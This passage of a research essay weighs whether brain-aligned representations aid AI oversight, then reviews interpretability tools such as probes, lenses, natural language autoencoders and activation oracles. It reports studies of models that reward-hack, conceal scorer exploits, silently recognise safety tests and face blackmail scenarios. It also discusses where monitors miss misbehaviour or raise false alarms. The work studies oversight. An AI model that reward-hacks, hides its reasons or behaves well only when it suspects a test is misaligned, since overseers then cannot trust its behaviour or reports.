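Merlin and Toneva mention the idea that models that match the brain may be safer and more trustworthy. They cite *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), which makes the case more cautiously.

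Developers already train models on human behaviour, such as written text and choices between answers. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues warn that a model can copy this behaviour through a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Brain recordings also reflect the process behind a decision, so training on them might lead a model to reach answers the way people do. They see the most promise where people can't easily describe or label what they are doing, as in moral judgement, and where researchers are interested in the state of mind itself, such as an intention to deceive.

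The roadmap also sets the demanding condition that brain data must supply either information that behaviour can't or the same information more cheaply. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, while the best rate the roadmap lists for decoding text from fMRI is about 7. A hundred hours of scanning at that rate would yield about 2.5 million bits, while a hundred hours of talking would yield about 14 million and require only a microphone. Brain recordings are also so noisy that the roadmap recommends at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds.

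According to the roadmap, nobody had yet used brain data to train a model in a way directly relevant to safety. One study tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no effect, possibly because there was too little data. Copying the brain could also reproduce human faults, such as waging war and favouring people who resemble oneself.

Even if training on brain data succeeds, it might do little for oversight. Mineault and colleagues divide AI safety into robustness, specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance, which includes oversight. They list training on brain data under robustness and specification, but not under assurance. They also prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing a model's abilities, but apart from better brain scores, the main benefit that brain-tuning studies have measured is greater ability.

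For assurance, the roadmap recommends borrowing the methods of neuroscience instead of its data. For example, researchers studying an image network found units that seemed to detect curves. They tested these units with curves at different angles, much as neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex, and then built a circuit by hand that behaved like the original. Understanding a model in this way can help an overseer tell whether it lacks knowledge or is deceiving people.

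But the roadmap also suggests that interpretability researchers may already have adopted much of what neuroscience can offer. Many neuroscience tools compensate for noisy, partial recordings, whereas researchers with access to an AI model can read every internal value exactly and change it at will. Mineault and colleagues think taking methods from AI back to neuroscience could now yield more.

### Steering a model along axes from the brain

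Since the roadmap appeared, *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) has come closest to using brain data to read a model. Andric took MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories and measured how closely the rhythms at different sensors were synchronized. He then used a regression to predict these patterns from properties of each word, including its frequency and part of speech. He averaged the predictions for each word, separated the averages into 20 axes, and labelled the axes by comparing them with word lists and ratings.

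A second regression located each axis in the internal states of TinyLlama, a small language model. Andric could then push the model along an axis while it wrote and see how the text changed. The strongest result came from an axis that tracks how common a word is, which changed the average frequency of the model's words by 0.92 standard deviations. A direction calculated without brain data, from 50 very common and 50 very rare words, had a larger effect of 1.67 standard deviations, but only the brain-derived axis also made the text more predictable to a language model. Pushing the model along an axis for living things changed how often the text mentioned them by only 0.17 standard deviations.

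The axes also depend heavily on the word properties that Andric put into the first regression. When he used only word frequency and part of speech, the four main axes came out nearly the same, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. That version could distinguish "promise" from "threat" only by how common the two nouns are and by the frequency and part of speech of the words around them. Andric treats the frequency axis as supervised, meaning that it reflects a property he supplied rather than one discovered in the brain. He did not test whether the axes help people understand what a model is doing.

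### Human judgements instead of brain scans

The strongest evidence that human-like representations make a model more reliable comes from a study that used no brain recordings. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) trained vision models on similarity judgements in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures. Models can do the same task by finding the two pictures whose embeddings are most alike and choosing the third.

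*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes the method and gives an example of the problem. Shown a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour.

The researchers already had millions of human choices, but these covered only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on them would memorise those images and lose other skills. The researchers therefore kept a strong vision model fixed and trained a small extra layer on the human choices. They used this "teacher" to generate millions of similar choices about a million new images, and trained other models on those.

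In these models, pictures of the same kind of thing moved closer together and pictures of very different things moved apart. The models also became better at learning a category from a single image and at handling images unlike their training data. The Decoder's *Human aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* reports a gain of up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong.

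According to a 2024 preprint of the same title, the models' agreement with people improved most for broad distinctions and less for fine ones. On one type of comparison, the models agreed with the majority choice more often than people agreed with each other (89.21 per cent). This is possible because the majority choice averages out individual differences, and it doesn't mean the models understand the pictures better than people do.

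The study supports one part of the hope behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, that it is useful for a model to share human categories. It also weakens the case for using brain scans to give models those categories, because people can make similarity judgements quickly and cheaply. The models were also more uncertain about the choices that took people longer. This could help an overseer decide when to check a model's answer, but the researchers did not test this.

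### Competence, robustness and understanding

None of these studies measured whether people could understand or monitor a model better:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin and Toneva | brain match, down and up | linguistic competence |
| Moussa and colleagues | brain match, up | brain scores and competence in speech tasks |
| Vaidya and colleagues | brain match, up | brain scores |
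| Aw and Toneva | training to summarise | brain scores and word prediction |
| Andric | internal states during writing | word choice and fluency |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | agreement with human judgements | agreement, competence and robustness |

A direct test could use existing brain recordings. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same hidden fault, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, then tune one copy on brain data and the other on shuffled brain data. After checking that the fault was equally strong in both, they could have a separate group of people examine each copy with the same interpretability tools and compare how often each group found the fault.

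## Reading model concepts without brain data

The argument that a shared hierarchy makes model concepts easier to oversee depends on people being able to read whatever a model shares with a brain. But a model state that resembles a brain state can be just as obscure as one that doesn't, and then the match is of little use to an overseer.

### People can't read their own cortex

Most of what a brain computes never reaches awareness. A listener locates a sound partly by comparing when it arrives at each ear, a difference of less than a thousandth of a second, but notices only the direction. Much of language is similar. English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", but few could state the rule they are following. Neuroscientists need scanners to study such computations because people can't report them by introspection.

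Even if a language model matched the brain perfectly, an overseer would therefore still have to work out what the numbers in the model mean. Neuroscientists haven't solved the equivalent problem for the brain, although the overseer would have better access to the model than they have to a brain.

The readable descriptions that Lepori and colleagues and Guo and colleagues reported, such as "emotions", came from the texts that activate each sparse feature, not from the brain recordings. An encoding model doesn't supply these meanings because it only links unlabelled numbers in a language model to an unlabelled patch of cortex. For example, it might predict a voxel by giving a weight of 0.7 to the twelfth number in the embedding and −0.4 to the 900th.

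*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) describes further steps for turning an encoding model into a verbal explanation of what a brain area responds to, and for testing that explanation. Researchers first fit an encoding model in the usual way. A language model then summarises the phrases for which the encoding model predicts the strongest activity, producing a short explanation for a voxel or area, such as "Locations". Finally, a language model writes new stories with paragraphs built around each explanation, and the researchers present these to people in the scanner. If an explanation is right, the area should respond more to the paragraphs built around it than to the others.

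Paragraphs about locations strongly activated three areas that earlier research had linked to places. Some other explanations didn't clearly match any known hypothesis and may suggest new ones. The new stories can also show that a label is wrong.

But here the language model helps to explain the brain, while an overseer needs to explain the model. If a brain area responds to places, the directions in a model that predict its activity probably have something to do with places, but this label could be no more precise than what neuroscientists know about the area. An overseer could get the same label more directly by giving the model texts about places and seeing which features become active.

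### Are shared concepts easier to name?

Defenders of the premise can reply that shared concepts are at least more likely to have words, because people coin words for distinctions they notice and want to discuss. A distinction that changes the brain activity of many listeners is a better candidate for a word than a quirk of punctuation that helps a model guess which website a text came from. The features that Lepori and colleagues found most often fit this reply fairly well, since several concern emotions, scenes and people.

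The reply supports using the match as a useful hint about which features people can read, but not much more. Suppose people could find accurate labels for 60 per cent of the features that predict brain activity and for 30 per cent of the rest. An overseer might then start with the first group. But the overseer can test each label directly, by checking whether it predicts which new texts activate the feature. Once a label has passed or failed that test, the feature's contribution to a brain score adds little evidence about whether people can read the feature.

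The features that best predict brain activity tend to be broad, and they may be easier to label simply because they are active in more texts. A fair comparison with other features would match the two groups on how often their features are active, have people label the features without knowing which group they come from, and score the labels on new texts.

Language models also learn from human writing, so people may have words for a model's concepts whether or not brain recordings reflect them. Studying a system that learned without any human examples better separates the effect of human writing from any effect of similarity to the brain.

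### Concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) distinguished the concepts that people and AlphaZero share from those that only AlphaZero has, and tried to teach people some of the latter. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

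They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal state. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared a continuation that it preferred with a worse one from the same position, and looked for a direction $v$ that separated them after every move $t$:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is AlphaZero's internal state in the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ is its state in the worse one. The method favours directions with few non-zero entries. Because the condition must hold over several moves, the direction is more likely to capture a plan than a detail of one position.

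Most directions found in this way were unsuitable for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed the concept. They kept the concept if this student then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty:** they checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's internal states during its own games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed a further 27.1 per cent.

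Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They next saw those puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
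| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. With so few players and puzzles, practice or an easier final round could explain part of the gain, but all four players improved.

The result weakens the case for relying on a prior match. People learned something from these concepts that they had not learned from human games, and they learned it from examples rather than a verbal definition. A concept can therefore become accessible to people who did not already share it, perhaps even if it has no name.

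An overseer would find this harder to repeat. The students were among the best chess players in the world, and AlphaZero's moves gave them a trustworthy answer to every puzzle. Nobody has comparably reliable answers about whether a language model's plan is honest. The grandmasters also learned to play more like AlphaZero, whereas an overseer has to recognise when a concept is active inside the system. The teachability filter also discarded nearly all the candidate concepts. People might have been able to learn some of those, since the filter tested them only on a weaker network, but an overseer can't choose to monitor only the concepts that are easy to teach.

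A second chess study suggests that human concepts may describe some layers much better than others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examines a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy was 50 to 65 per cent. Concept recognition also fell by 10 to 20 per cent in games with shuffled starting positions, where memorised openings don't help.

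The deeper layers may still contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to extract. But if they don't, an overseer who reads only familiar concepts would miss much of what makes the system strong. Hong and colleagues raised a similar concern about language models after finding that the brain match peaked early in their largest model.

### Neurons, probes and lenses

Overseers have more reason to look inside language models as the models' written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks towards work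 that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

The simplest approach is to examine a model's neurons, the units of the small network inside each layer. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons often seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. When researchers first studied the image network InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent did.

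Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis about networks in general. If the InceptionV1 result holds up, engineering choices can greatly affect how readable a network is, even when the training data is the same.

Neurons have played a more modest role in tests on language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours introduced by further training, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

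A probe is a classifier trained to detect one property from a model's internal state. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this cheating and presents the probes as needing little enough compute to run in real time. A probe needs no brain data, but someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it, so a probe can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

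Lenses require less advance knowledge. The Jacobian lens, for example, measures how small changes in a middle layer's state affect later processing, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the result to convert a state into a list of words. Some positions give noisy measurements that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe an improved version that groups similar states, measures each group separately, and learns to discard the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But a list of words can leave out how the words are related, such as who is deceiving whom.

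### Translating internal states into English

Sentences can express such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the model's internal state at a single token and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens of English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ close to the original $h$. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

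$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The translators for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to make sense to people. In some early runs, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the score kept rising. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on ordinary English summaries of the text the model had just read, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so their wording probably didn't contain a hidden code. The descriptions are readable because the verbaliser starts as a language model that can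 already write English, and its training uses no brain data.

A high score also doesn't make a description true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the measure compares lists of numbers, not claims. One description falsely stated that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty. Such a claim can still help the reconstructor because it points towards the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones harmed reconstruction most, but removing false but related ones did more harm than removing irrelevant ones.

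The researchers call the rate of false claims "substantial", and it stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. These checks concern what the text contained, which anyone can verify. Nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs or intentions in the same way, so the translator's error rate on those is unknown.

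Like the brain match, the translator handles broad subjects better than details. But researchers can test its descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into internal states, and pushed the model's internal state in the direction of the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

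This is evidence that the description captured something that affects the model's choice, which an encoding model can't show. But when the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, they succeeded only about half the time.

### What translators find and miss

One use is detecting when a model represents a situation as a safety test without saying so. Such a model might behave well only because it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the states at 50 random tokens in each Opus 4.6 response into descriptions, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed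 the same on all eleven.

The translator also missed cases. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the translator flagged testing in fewer responses than the model mentioned it in its own writing. The randomly sampled tokens often didn't include the relevant passage, but the translator also left testing out of its descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention of it.

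Another experiment tested whether translators help with a full investigation. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The model had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved this way. With a translator, the agent could find the cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that linked them.

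Output from a translator at a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring errors as a general idea, while output from one at a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits. A shared hierarchy was supposed to help researchers choose between such layers, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier one based on previous work on the model's features.

It is less clear where the verbaliser got its information. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also indirectly learned about the fictional study and might have drawn on its own memory instead of reading the state it received. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses this problem more generally and finds that some explanations reflect the verbaliser's own processing. Either source may be enough for an investigator who wants to know what a model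 has learned, but a monitor that has to judge why a model took a particular action needs information from the state itself.

The same paper argues that an overseer can learn more from a translator than from the transcript only if the internal state contains something that the input doesn't, such as a secret learned in training. Many of the standard tests don't require such information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on the five tests they used to track the translators' progress.

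Overseers can also ask a second language model about the first one's internal states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that receive those states along with a question, such as whether the first model is hiding a word. The oracles are trained on questions with known answers, and their tests include finding secrets that researchers had trained into a model. Specific questions are convenient, but an oracle can use the question itself to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10 per cent.

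*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that oracles give no indication of how certain they are. Asking several times and keeping only the answers that agree reduces invented answers, but it doesn't help if the oracle makes the same mistake each time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles given further training. An oracle's answer can omit a concept that is present in the model's state, so an answer that reports no deception doesn't rule it out.

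Anthropic used translators in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check for unspoken test awareness in future audits. Lindsey sees an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal states directly. False alarms are a serious obstacle for such monitors because misbehaviour is rare in everyday use. In the study of test awareness, the translator flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4 per cent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A monitor that caught all misbehaviour but had the same false-alarm rate would raise 100 true alarms and about 40,000 false ones in a million conversations, if one conversation in 10,000 involved misbehaviour.
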